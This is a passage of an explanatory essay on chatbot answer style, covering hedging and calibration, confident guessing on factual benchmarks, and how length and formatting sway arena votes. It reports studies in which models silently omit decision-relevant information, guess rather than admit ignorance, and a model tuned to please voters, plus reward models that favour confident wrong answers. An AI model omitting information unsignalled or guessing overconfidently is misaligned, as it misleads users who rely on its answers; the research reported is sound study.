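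This is a practical problem for chatbots that remember their users' preferences. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) describes tests in which a stored note that the user prefers short answers led models to leave out information that mattered to a decision. For three of the models, the answers gave no sign of having been simplified in 78% to 93% of these omissions. Notes about the user's traits that didn't mention length also increased omissions, but the answers then more often indicated that they were simplified.

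A remembered preference may be months old when it leads the model to omit a warning, and the model applies it to every question. Someone who wanted short answers about recipes may want a full one about a mortgage. However, some of the omissions may come from giving the model extra text of any kind. In the test, adding irrelevant notes raised the Gemini model's rate of missing information from 16% to 28%.

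This defence covers caveats that could change what the reader does, but not a restated question, a closing summary or a warning that applies to everyone. Including useful caveats also doesn't mean the reader must get through 600 words before finding out what to do. A model can put the answer first and the details after it, so the electrician can stop early and the beginner can read on.

### What each complaint predicts about a model

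A generic model will probably answer the same open-ended request in similar ways each time, and a rival model's answer may not differ much. This matters to someone who wants ten product names, but it is no reason to expect the model to get a drug dose wrong or write a broken program, since correct answers to those requests should be alike.

It also doesn't show that the model can't produce other answers. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for a metaphor in five ways, one of which asked the model to answer as a poet known for startling imagery. Every rewording increased the variety of the answers by most of their measures. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise by more than chance could explain, and nobody judged whether the new metaphors were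 any good. A user can therefore get something other than the river metaphor fairly often, but perhaps only one of a few other ideas.

Complaints about length predict how much time a model will waste on questions that have short answers, but they are very weak evidence of what the model can do. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of requests that need only a brief reply. The least wordy model overall was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, which is far less capable than many of the models it beat. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation was only 0.21 across 57 models and could be due to chance.

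On harder work, wordier models may be better. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models with longer answers tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.7. Length itself probably didn't help, because GPT-5.5 came second with about 990 words per answer, one of the shortest averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words, while the experts' reference answers averaged 536. At 240 words a minute, Sonnet's answers would take nearly ten minutes to read and the experts' just over two. A lawyer would have good reason to resent the extra reading, but on this test would usually be wrong to conclude that the wordier model knew less law.

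## Is hedging a fault of style or a report of uncertainty?

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the commitment to a claim, such as "may" or "it depends". Hedges take up space, so readers who want shorter answers often want fewer of them. But removing a hedge can make a sentence false, so an editor can't cut hedges as freely as compliments, even though critics usually treat hedging as a fault of style, like padding or false warmth. Someone relying on last year's timetable can fairly say, "The last train probably leaves at 11:40." If the timetable has changed, the same sentence without "probably" is false.

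### Four kinds of hedge and a test for them

A hedge is useful if deleting it would change what the reader should believe or do. The table applies this deletion test to four invented sentences.

| What the hedge does | Example | What changes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports real doubt | "The last train probably leaves at 11:40." | The reader doesn't check the time and may miss the train. |
| States a condition | "If you are over 65, take half the usual dose." | Younger patients take too little. |
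| Avoids taking a side | "Whether the voting age should be 16 depends on what you value." | The sentence becomes a political opinion. |
| Carries no information | "It could be argued that sleep is generally important for health." | Nothing. |

The third kind causes the most argument. The Vermont students who called AI writing "super neutral" objected to something like it, but a chatbot may have good reason not to tell millions of people how to vote. On a settled question, though, the same wording is an error of content. "Whether vaccines cause autism depends on whom you ask" suggests a live scientific dispute where there is none, so a plain "no" would be more accurate.

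The deletion test requires looking at the whole sentence and knowing something about its subject. In "this tablet may cause drowsiness", "may" means that some people get drowsy and others don't, but in "regular practice may improve your playing", a writer could delete it. A reader who doesn't know whether the train time is in doubt can find "probably" annoying but can't judge whether it belongs there.

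Sometimes the doubt is real but the wording is still bad. "It may perhaps be possible that the train leaves at 11:40" has three hedges where one would do. Cutting two of them improves the style and still conveys the doubt.

### What "probably" ought to mean

Calibration is the match between how confident a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. Suppose a writer uses "probably" to mean a 70% chance. Of ten claims marked "probably", about seven should be right. The writer may be too cautious if all ten are right, or too confident if only four are. Deleting the word from ten claims by a well-calibrated writer would typically leave three false statements without the warning that they might be wrong.

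Ten claims are too few to judge a writer's calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated writer who is 70% confident in each claim would get five or fewer right 15% of the time, and nine or more right another 15%. With 100 claims, the number right would usually fall between 61 and 79.

A hedging word doesn't have an exact value, either. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) assigns each hedging phrase a spread of confidence levels, based on up to 180 scores for sentences that contain it. The rating instructions in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treat "likely" as more assertive than "probable", a distinction many readers wouldn't notice. Even an honest writer will be misunderstood if they use a word to mean 80% and the reader takes it to mean 60%.

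Hedges can also be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who is right 70% of the time and attaches "probably" to every claim is perfectly calibrated, but the reader still can't tell which claims to check. Hedges help with that only if they appear on a larger share of wrong claims than of right ones, which means a likelihood ratio above 1.

### Do models' hedges match their confidence?

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, so readers could learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they asked it the same question several more times and counted how many new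 answers contradicted the sentence. If 3 out of 10 did, the confidence was 0.7. For each hedge, they then averaged the confidence of all the sentences that contained it.

Models' average confidence was similar from one hedge to another, even though their confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. These averages also shifted from task to task. An average taken from one set of questions missed the model's actual confidence on similar questions by 0.08 to 0.16, and on a different set by 0.12 to 0.29. For most models, the same hedge tended to go with higher confidence on question sets the model answered more accurately. So "I think" may signal more confidence on an easy subject than on a hard one, and a reader who doesn't know the subject can't correct for that.

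Whether a model hedged at all was more informative than which hedge it chose. When Liu and Cohan counted unhedged sentences as one of the categories, Qwen3-32B ranked the categories in much the same order across tasks, with a correlation of 0.88. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell to 0.27. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39.

These figures measure whether a model would repeat its answer, not whether the answer is right. A model that has learned a wrong date may give it every time, and then even a hedge that matched its confidence wouldn't warn the reader. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) checked hedges against the truth. In one version of the experiment, an AI system hedged when its internal estimates were uncertain. It hedged on 29 turns where it was wrong and 13 where it was right, so about three in ten of its warnings were false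 alarms.

### Confident wording gets better marks

Developers could train models to hedge more accurately, but the people who rate answers may not reward it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo gave five models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. The more assertive an answer seemed, the higher raters scored its overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Judging by the researchers' own check of a sample, raters who looked for mistakes also missed more factual errors in assertive answers.

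The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the raters thought the cautious answers had more and gave them the lowest marks for quality. In this experiment, then, dislike of a hesitant tone was a misleading guide to accuracy. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, though, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Those models are now very old, but much newer reward models still prefer confident wording. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that led a standard leaderboard at the time. They took questions with known answers and began some responses with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A sensible reward model that knows the subject would rank an unhedged right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and an unhedged wrong answer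 last.

All five models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over the wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a chat model on such scores would reward it for leaving out expressions of doubt, including when readers most need them.

Fein and colleagues then reduced the bias by averaging the difference between a reward model's internal activity for hedged answers and for direct ones, and subtracting that component before the model scored an answer. The reward models still scored direct answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, but they now scored hedged answers higher on questions where they couldn't. Their average score on a general test stayed at 70.1%, so the penalty on hedging apparently wasn't necessary for recognising good answers.

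The experiment used one stock hedge and questions with checkable answers, and the researchers didn't train a chat model with the repaired scores. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about people, because reward models can exaggerate or distort what raters like.

### A model can sound cautious and still guess

Models that hedge too much in conversation might be expected to admit ignorance readily, but many of them don't. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of hard factual questions for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. The models can't use search or other tools. Their instructions tell them that admitting they don't know is better than getting the answer wrong. The firm then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate, which is really a rate of guessing:

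guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + unanswered questions)

The rate excludes questions that a model answers correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in November 2026. This means that Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not that 59% of its answers were wrong. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly, so Astra combines wide knowledge with a strong tendency to guess.

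Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates for other models, along with an overall score. In the original test, that score was the number of right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions. The published figures for both Gemini models fit that formula, so it also gives an estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 48.

| Model | Guessing rate | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions |
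|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65 | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | about 2 |

If we ignore partly right answers, about one in five of Opus's answers was wrong, compared with about one in 24 of Argon's. But Opus also got about 17 more questions right. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Opus comes out slightly ahead, by 48 to 46. If it does twice as much harm, Argon leads by 44 to 31. Argon would therefore be safer for questions where mistakes are dangerous, such as those about drug doses, though Opus would do better in a pub quiz.

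Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the revised test behind these rates, which uses 3,000 private questions. According to the firm's 2026 announcement (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the revision removed questions that were public or had become too easy, so the new rates shouldn't be compared with those from 2025. Other developers' "hallucination rates" may measure something different. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and later 2%, whereas Artificial Analysis gave that model 50%. These figures are so far apart that they almost certainly have different denominators.

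A softer tone wouldn't necessarily lower a model's guessing rate. Under the original grading rules, a question counts as unanswered only if the model refuses, leaves it blank, says it doesn't know or asks for more information. One sample question is about which Arkansas county contained the farm in a 1963 court case. The correct answer is Faulkner County, so "It was most likely Polk County" would be graded wrong despite the hedge. In another example, the model says it doesn't know and then suggests two names, one of them correct, and the question counts as unanswered. A reader learns more about the model's knowledge from an unhedged "I don't know" than from "most likely".

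The test can't measure how often models soften their guesses, because models are told to give only the answer. So it doesn't refute the complaint that models hedge too much in essays and advice, and the same model could have both faults.

Ordinary benchmarks may encourage models to guess. Jackson and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages −0.6 points, and guessing scores better than admitting ignorance only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

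### The case against habitual hedging

Critics are still right that hedging everything makes a model's answers less useful. Suppose someone asks how to repaint a bedroom in an old house and gets ten cautions. Nine are minor, such as that colours may look different in daylight or that drying times can vary. The tenth, that sanding the old paint may release lead dust, is the only one that could prevent serious harm, and a reader who has learned to skim past the word "may" could miss it.

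*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) looked for empty hedges in 225 argumentative texts, divided equally among human experts, other human writers and four commercial models. Bakhshi separated "genuine" markers, such as "probably" or "judging by the biopsy results", from "performed" ones, such as calling a subject "deeply nuanced" without saying what makes it so. The table gives the number of each per 100 sentences.

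| Writers | Genuine | Performed |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.3 | 5.7 |
| Other people | 18.2 | 5.8 |
| Models | 24.2 | 11.4 |

Overall, the models used markers only slightly more often than the experts did, at 35.6 and 34.0. But about a third of the models' markers were empty, compared with a sixth of the experts'. The models also left the question open at the end of 24% of their texts, compared with 2.7% for the experts. These figures support the complaint that too many of the models' hedges are uninformative more than the complaint that models hedge too much.

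The counts call for some caution because a language model did the labelling, and Bakhshi didn't systematically check it against human judgment. The chat models' prompts also included instructions to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, which the human writers didn't get. Bakhshi thinks these instructions probably reduced the empty hedging, but they could just as easily have increased it.

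Readers respond to hedges in the right places. In one condition of *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, the researchers put hedges only on the AI's wrong turns. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. That condition had only 36 wrong turns, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, acceptance fell by 16 percentage points on the errors it flagged and by 18 points on correct turns. Neither fall was statistically significant, and there was no sign that these hedges helped people tell right turns from wrong ones.

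Critics also object that habitual hedging shifts responsibility to the reader. People sometimes hedge to protect themselves, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research showing that hedging can help speakers keep their credibility if they turn out to be wrong. A chatbot that ends every answer about tax with "consult a professional" protects its developer in a similar way, whether or not anything in the answer is doubtful. The reader still has to work out what might be wrong, and is usually less able to do so than the model. Some of that work belongs to the reader, since no model can know everything about a person's finances, but a specific caveat such as "this uses last year's threshold, so check whether it changed in April" tells the reader where to look.

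## How far do length and formatting sway votes between models?

Critics often want shorter, plainer AI answers, but people who compare two answers side by side tend to vote for the longer one with more formatting. The best-known rankings of chat models come from votes like these. If length and formatting win votes by themselves, a showy model could rank above a more capable one that writes plainly.

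### From votes to ratings

On Arena and similar sites, known as arenas, the user votes for one of two anonymous answers, declares a tie or rejects both, and only then learns which models wrote them. Arena opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. It had collected more than 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people by January 2024 (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024) and more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025 (Caoui, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, 2025).

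The operators can't just rank models by the share of votes they win, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look too good. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a strength, *s*. If A is three times as strong as B, A should win three votes in every four. In general:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Writing each strength as e^β and dividing the top and bottom by e^(β_A) gives the form that arenas use:

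P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in strength, the same formula that links a reward model's scores to people's choices. The arena's software searches for the β values that make the recorded votes most probable.

If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so A is ahead by ln(1.5), about 0.41. If B is ahead of C by the same amount, A should be ahead of C by 0.81 and win 69% of the votes between them, even if voters have never compared the two directly. If voters have compared them and the result was different, the software finds the values that best fit all the votes.

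Most arenas then multiply the β values by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and set the average to a round number such as 1,000. A's lead over B becomes 70 points. A model that leads another by 100 points wins 64% of the votes between them.

### Adding length and formatting to the formula

A rating calculated this way reflects everything that wins votes, including length and formatting. In August 2024, the Berkeley group that then ran the site introduced an adjustment called style control, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds a term to the formula for each feature of style:

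P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each *z* is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is a coefficient that the software estimates from the votes along with the models' strengths. LMSYS used four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Because each model has its own β, the coefficients depend mainly on whether a model wins more often when its answers are longer or more formatted, relative to its opponents' answers, than they usually are.

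The length feature starts as a proportion:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, the difference in length divided by the total is 20/60, or 0.33. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens it is only 0.02, which reflects that nobody would notice a 20-token gap between answers that long. The software then divides this value by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. If the standard deviation were 0.3, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would have nearly twice as many tokens.

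In the formula, γ is added to β, so both are in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). In its April 2025 analysis, Arena estimated the length coefficient at 0.238, or about 41 rating points. Suppose model A is weaker than model B by 0.1, or about 17 points, but its answer is one standard deviation longer and otherwise similar in style. A's log-odds of winning are −0.1 + 0.238 = 0.138, so it wins about 53% of the votes, compared with 47.5% if the answers were equally long.

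Length therefore changes about six votes in 100, enough to turn A's narrow loss into a narrow win. Some published formulas measure strength in units of 400 points instead. On that scale, a deficit of 0.1 would be 40 points, and the longer answer would only bring A to a tie.

### What the adjustment changed in 2024 and 2025

LMSYS wanted to know why OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low, when users' experience suggested otherwise. After adjusting for length and formatting, LMSYS found that GPT-4o mini fell from sixth to eleventh and xAI's Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth, and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. ChatGPT's latest model stayed first, so style didn't explain its lead.

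Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so when the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists absorbed some of its effect and rose to 0.111. Developers have long since replaced all these models, so the rank changes don't apply to current ones.

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the adjustment to emoji and tone. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the models' tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7, which wrote more neutrally, rose. Meta had customised that version of Maverick to please voters, according to a statement from the site quoted in Willison (2025).

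Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this raw win rate also reflects which models wrote the positive answers and how good those answers were. In the adjusted analysis, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029, about an eighth of the one for length, and the coefficient for emoji was close to zero. Very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to requests such as "Roast me", where an insulting answer does what the user asked.

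The style-adjusted ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which analyzes votes from that spring and summer, describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time.

### A small arena with larger effects

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the coefficients again with much newer models. They had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same base model, then invited people at a conference and online to vote on the results. Each agent received the votes on its own model and had three days to improve the model before a second round of voting in October 2026. For comparison, the arena also included NVIDIA's chat version of the base model.

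The table sets their coefficients beside those from Arena. Each one applies to a difference of one standard deviation.

| Feature | Arena, August 2024 | Arena, April 2025 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

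The RSI Arena figures are imprecise because they come from only 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second. The first-round coefficient for length could plausibly be anything from just below zero to 0.37. The coefficient for bold text went from substantial to nothing within two weeks, probably because there were too few votes to separate the effects of features that usually appear together. The clearest difference from Arena is in lists, where the coefficient's whole plausible range was above Arena's figure in both rounds.

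If two models are equally strong and one's answer is a standard deviation higher than the other's on all four features, the 2024 Arena coefficients predict that it wins 58% of the votes, compared with 66% using the coefficients from the first round of RSI Arena.

In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when more than 6.7 times as long. These raw figures exaggerate the influence of length, because the models that people liked best also tended to write the longest answers.

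The adjustment narrowed the range of ratings among the agents' models from 365 points to 208. NVIDIA's model led the one trained by GPT-6 Astra by 1,182 to 1,161 before the adjustment, but afterwards they were nearly level at 1,094 and 1,095.

### 137,293 French votes

The most detailed study of style and votes uses Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent analysed 137,293 French-language votes in which the user picked a winner. Their rankings cover the 116 models with at least 100 votes. They measured only the text on the screen when the user voted, because about 11% of the conversations continued afterwards.

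The analysis started with five kinds of formatting, then added length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. The table shows, for each kind of formatting, how much the odds of winning rose when an answer was one standard deviation ahead. The last column uses a slightly smaller set of votes.

| Feature | Considered alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
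|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

An 11% rise in the odds means that the answer with more bold text wins an otherwise even contest 52.6% of the time. Most of the figures shrink from left to right because the features overlap. Lists look important when analyzed alone, but once the analysis includes the other features, their effect is too small to distinguish from chance.

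Length raised the odds by 8.3% in the full analysis. This figure isn't directly comparable with Arena's coefficient, because the French study used the plain difference in tokens instead of the proportion.

Bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning. The researchers measured variety as the share of distinct words in each run of 50 words, averaged over the answer. Unlike a simple count of distinct words, this average hardly depends on length. An answer with vocabulary one standard deviation more varied had 16.8% higher odds of winning, which would give it 53.9% of the votes in an otherwise even contest.

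That result gives some support to critics who complain of repetitive prose. But technical terms and specific details also make vocabulary more varied, so voters may have been responding to content. When the researchers ignored capitalized words, as a rough way to exclude names, the figure fell only to 13.3%, though this test can't exclude other kinds of specific detail.

Much of the raw pattern comes from differences between models. Before the researchers controlled for which model wrote each answer, varied vocabulary was associated with 32.3% higher odds and bold text with 29.1% higher odds. Evidently, models that people liked for other reasons also tended to use varied vocabulary and bold text.

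The link between bold text and winning was also much weaker in longer conversations. Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single question, but only 3.1% higher odds when they had asked more than one. The figure for vocabulary hardly changed. Perhaps bold text matters less once people have seen how a model handles a follow-up question. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may want different things from an answer.

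Small effects on individual votes can still change a ranking considerably. After the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The overall order was still similar, with a correlation of 0.93 between the adjusted and original ratings. The large moves probably happened where many models had nearly the same rating. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting alone, the higher-rated model changed in only 5.3% of the pairings that users had voted on.

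### Do adjusted rankings measure capability better?

If irrelevant formatting distorts the votes, removing its influence should bring a ranking closer to benchmark results, which don't depend on what voters like. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this by comparing three versions of the French ranking with seven benchmarks. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Original ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
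|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many benchmarks combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
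| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the ranking's agreement with all seven benchmarks. The full adjustment lowered it with six and raised it with Aider Polyglot, which had only ten models to compare. Chance could explain each of these differences, so they don't show that adjustment makes the ranking worse. The seven results also aren't independent, because many of the same models appear in several of them and the Epoch index combines many benchmarks.

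The formatting adjustment is unlikely to have greatly improved the correlation with the Epoch index across these 38 models, since the plausible range for the change is −0.08 to +0.05. For LiveBench, the range is −0.49 to +0.10, which is too wide to be of much use.

The comparison also leaves out some of the models that the adjustment affects most. On Compar:IA's live site in July 2026, turning style control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The researchers couldn't match either model to a score on the Epoch index. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but only because they already expect GPT-5.3 to be the better model.

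For two Gemini models that do have scores, the adjustment moved the ranking slightly further from the index. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 10 places above Gemini 3.1 Pro before the adjustment and 15 places above it afterwards, although Pro scores about 155 on the index and Flash about 140.

Zilinskas works for Compar:IA, which shows the adjusted ranking by default, so a finding in favour of the adjustment would have supported its choice. But the researchers conclude that neither ranking is a definitive measure of quality and recommend publishing both.

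Across the ten models in RSI Arena, progress on benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73 with the original ratings and 0.72 with the adjusted ones. This is weak evidence with so few models, but it also gives no sign that the adjustment brings a ranking closer to capability.

### Length can carry substance

If longer answers are often better, adjusting for length removes useful information. Suppose one model usually mentions the exception that applies to the user's case and its rival doesn't. The first model's answers are one standard deviation longer, and it leads by 0.3 in log-odds, so it wins 57% of the votes. With a length coefficient of 0.238, the adjustment attributes most of that lead to length and leaves 0.062, or 52% of the votes. The model loses about 41 Elo points that it earned by including the exception. That loss would be fair if the extra words were padding, but the calculation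 is the same in both cases because it uses only the number of tokens.

LMSYS acknowledged this problem from the start, giving the example that working through a reasoning question step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it better. Caoui, who studied more than 85,000 votes from Arena, likewise warns that the estimated preference for length probably includes a preference for complete answers.

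To test reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen answers, and people chose the longer version in only about a third of pairs. If people reject length added for its own sake but vote for longer answers on arenas, the longer answers there probably contain something people want. The comparison is loose because the two groups judged different texts.

The French votes also fit this explanation. An extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among answers shorter than the median, but by only 6.3% among answers that were already long. Extra words are more likely to supply something missing from a two-line answer than from a two-page one.

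In RSI Arena, the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash finished last in the first round, and many of its answers were very short. After its agent received the votes, the median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the model's length-adjusted rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's to 35 below. Either the longer answers were also better, or the adjustment removed too little of the effect of length. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length, so a model could also improve without writing longer answers.

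The estimated effect of length also depends on the statistical assumptions. Caoui's coefficient for length was 0.086 in the simplest analysis and 0.694 in one that allowed preferences to vary between users and requests. The second analysis assumes users' tastes follow a bell curve, and its figures imply that about a quarter of users would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. An adjustment that deducts the same amount for everybody can't represent both these users and those who prefer longer answers.

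All these studies are observational. The researchers analysed answers as the models wrote them, without changing the length or formatting. A difficult question may call for a longer answer and also favour a more capable model. Including each model's strength in the formula accounts for its usual quality, but not for an answer that is both longer and more accurate than usual.

Even if the adjustment worked perfectly, the remaining score would reflect not only skill but anything else that influences votes, such as tone, refusals and speed. Caoui found that voters disliked tentative answers in every kind of request, though some of the hesitation may have been justified. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also received fewer votes than their benchmark scores would predict, probably because they are slower. The company Scale adjusts for loading time in its own arena,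 according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, but an adjustment can only account for features that someone has measured.

### The case for counting presentation

LMSYS, the group behind Arena, wrote that from the standpoint of human preference, "it’s not just what you say, but how you say it". On this view, the original ranking fairly records what users want, including presentation. Someone comparing six phones, for example, may get more from a table than from six paragraphs with the same facts.

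Voters seem to care whether formatting suits the task. Caoui found that tables helped most when people wanted information or practical guidance, but helped little or even lost votes in writing tasks. In the French study, bold text helped in all 14 subjects but showed no sign of helping in translations, where there is seldom reason to emphasise a phrase. Zilinskas and colleagues also cite a review of 103 studies in which headings and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they had read. Those studies concerned teaching materials, so the benefit may not extend to chatbot answers.

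Some influences on votes have nothing to do with an answer's quality, such as the side of the screen it appears on. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons in March 2026 and found that people in them favoured the answer on the left. When it started counting these votes in its rankings in May, it added a term to the formula to correct for this. That correction removes nothing of value, whereas correcting for length or bold text might, because they can be part of what makes an answer useful.

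The defence justifies the original ranking as a guide to which answers people will like, but not as a measure of capability. The defence also depends on how people will use the answer, because bold type that may have won the vote is no use to someone who plans to paste the text into an email.

Rankings can also change how models write. In Caoui's data, the average answer grew from 563 tokens in the summer of 2024 to 995 in the spring and summer of 2025, and the average number of bold passages rose from 6 to 18. This doesn't prove that developers were chasing votes, since newer models' answers may contain more information. The formula depends only on the differences between answers, so if every developer doubles the length of its model's answers, no model gains in the ranking and readers have twice as much to read.

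## Are the answers and models people like the better ones?

Votes can reflect accuracy only if voters notice mistakes. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested whether they do by planting mistakes in answers and asking people to choose between them. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 questions that need no specialist knowledge, such as how to deal with stress. One version was correct and about 100 words long. Three others contained one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones, and two imitated English learners by including spelling or grammar mistakes. Each of these six also had a short form of about 50 words.

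The major errors were obvious. One answer recommended relieving stress with ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

### Who noticed the errors?

The judges were 377 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, and two AI models of the time. Wu and Aji call the second group experts, though its members had no special knowledge of the subjects. Each judge compared two answers at a time and could declare a tie. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings, which start at 1,000 and count a tie as half a win.

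| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,091 | 1,162 | 1,482 | 1,320 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1,029 | 1,096 | 1,052 |
| One minor factual error | 1,074 | 1,137 | 1,415 | 1,265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1,032 | 1,024 | 1,206 | 1,182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1,025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1,041 | 1,138 | 1,213 | 1,126 |
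| Grammar mistakes | 1,015 | 1,108 | 771 | 904 |

The crowd workers rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, so the long answers would win about 58% of comparisons between the two. Based on the experts' ratings, the short correct answers would win 69%.

Wu and Aji conclude that judges prefer answers with factual errors to short or ungrammatical ones, but their figures don't support this for all the judges. The experts rated answers with major errors below both short and ungrammatical ones. The crowd workers rated answers with major errors and ungrammatical answers almost the same. The conclusion about grammar best fits the two AI judges, both now long obsolete, which rated ungrammatical answers below those with major errors.

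The crowd workers preferred the fully correct long answer to the one with major errors, but only by enough for it to win 59% of comparisons, against 83% for the experts. Careless clicking or a habit of declaring ties would produce ratings that close together. The experts' ratings are less precise because they judged only 200 pairs, or about 33 comparisons for each version. Chance could easily shift one of those ratings by 100 points, so the experts' preference for short correct answers over answers with major errors is uncertain, but the much larger gap behind the 83% is probably real.

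### Separate marks for accuracy

As a remedy, Wu and Aji had judges compare the answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language instead of giving a single verdict. They then calculated an Elo rating for each criterion.

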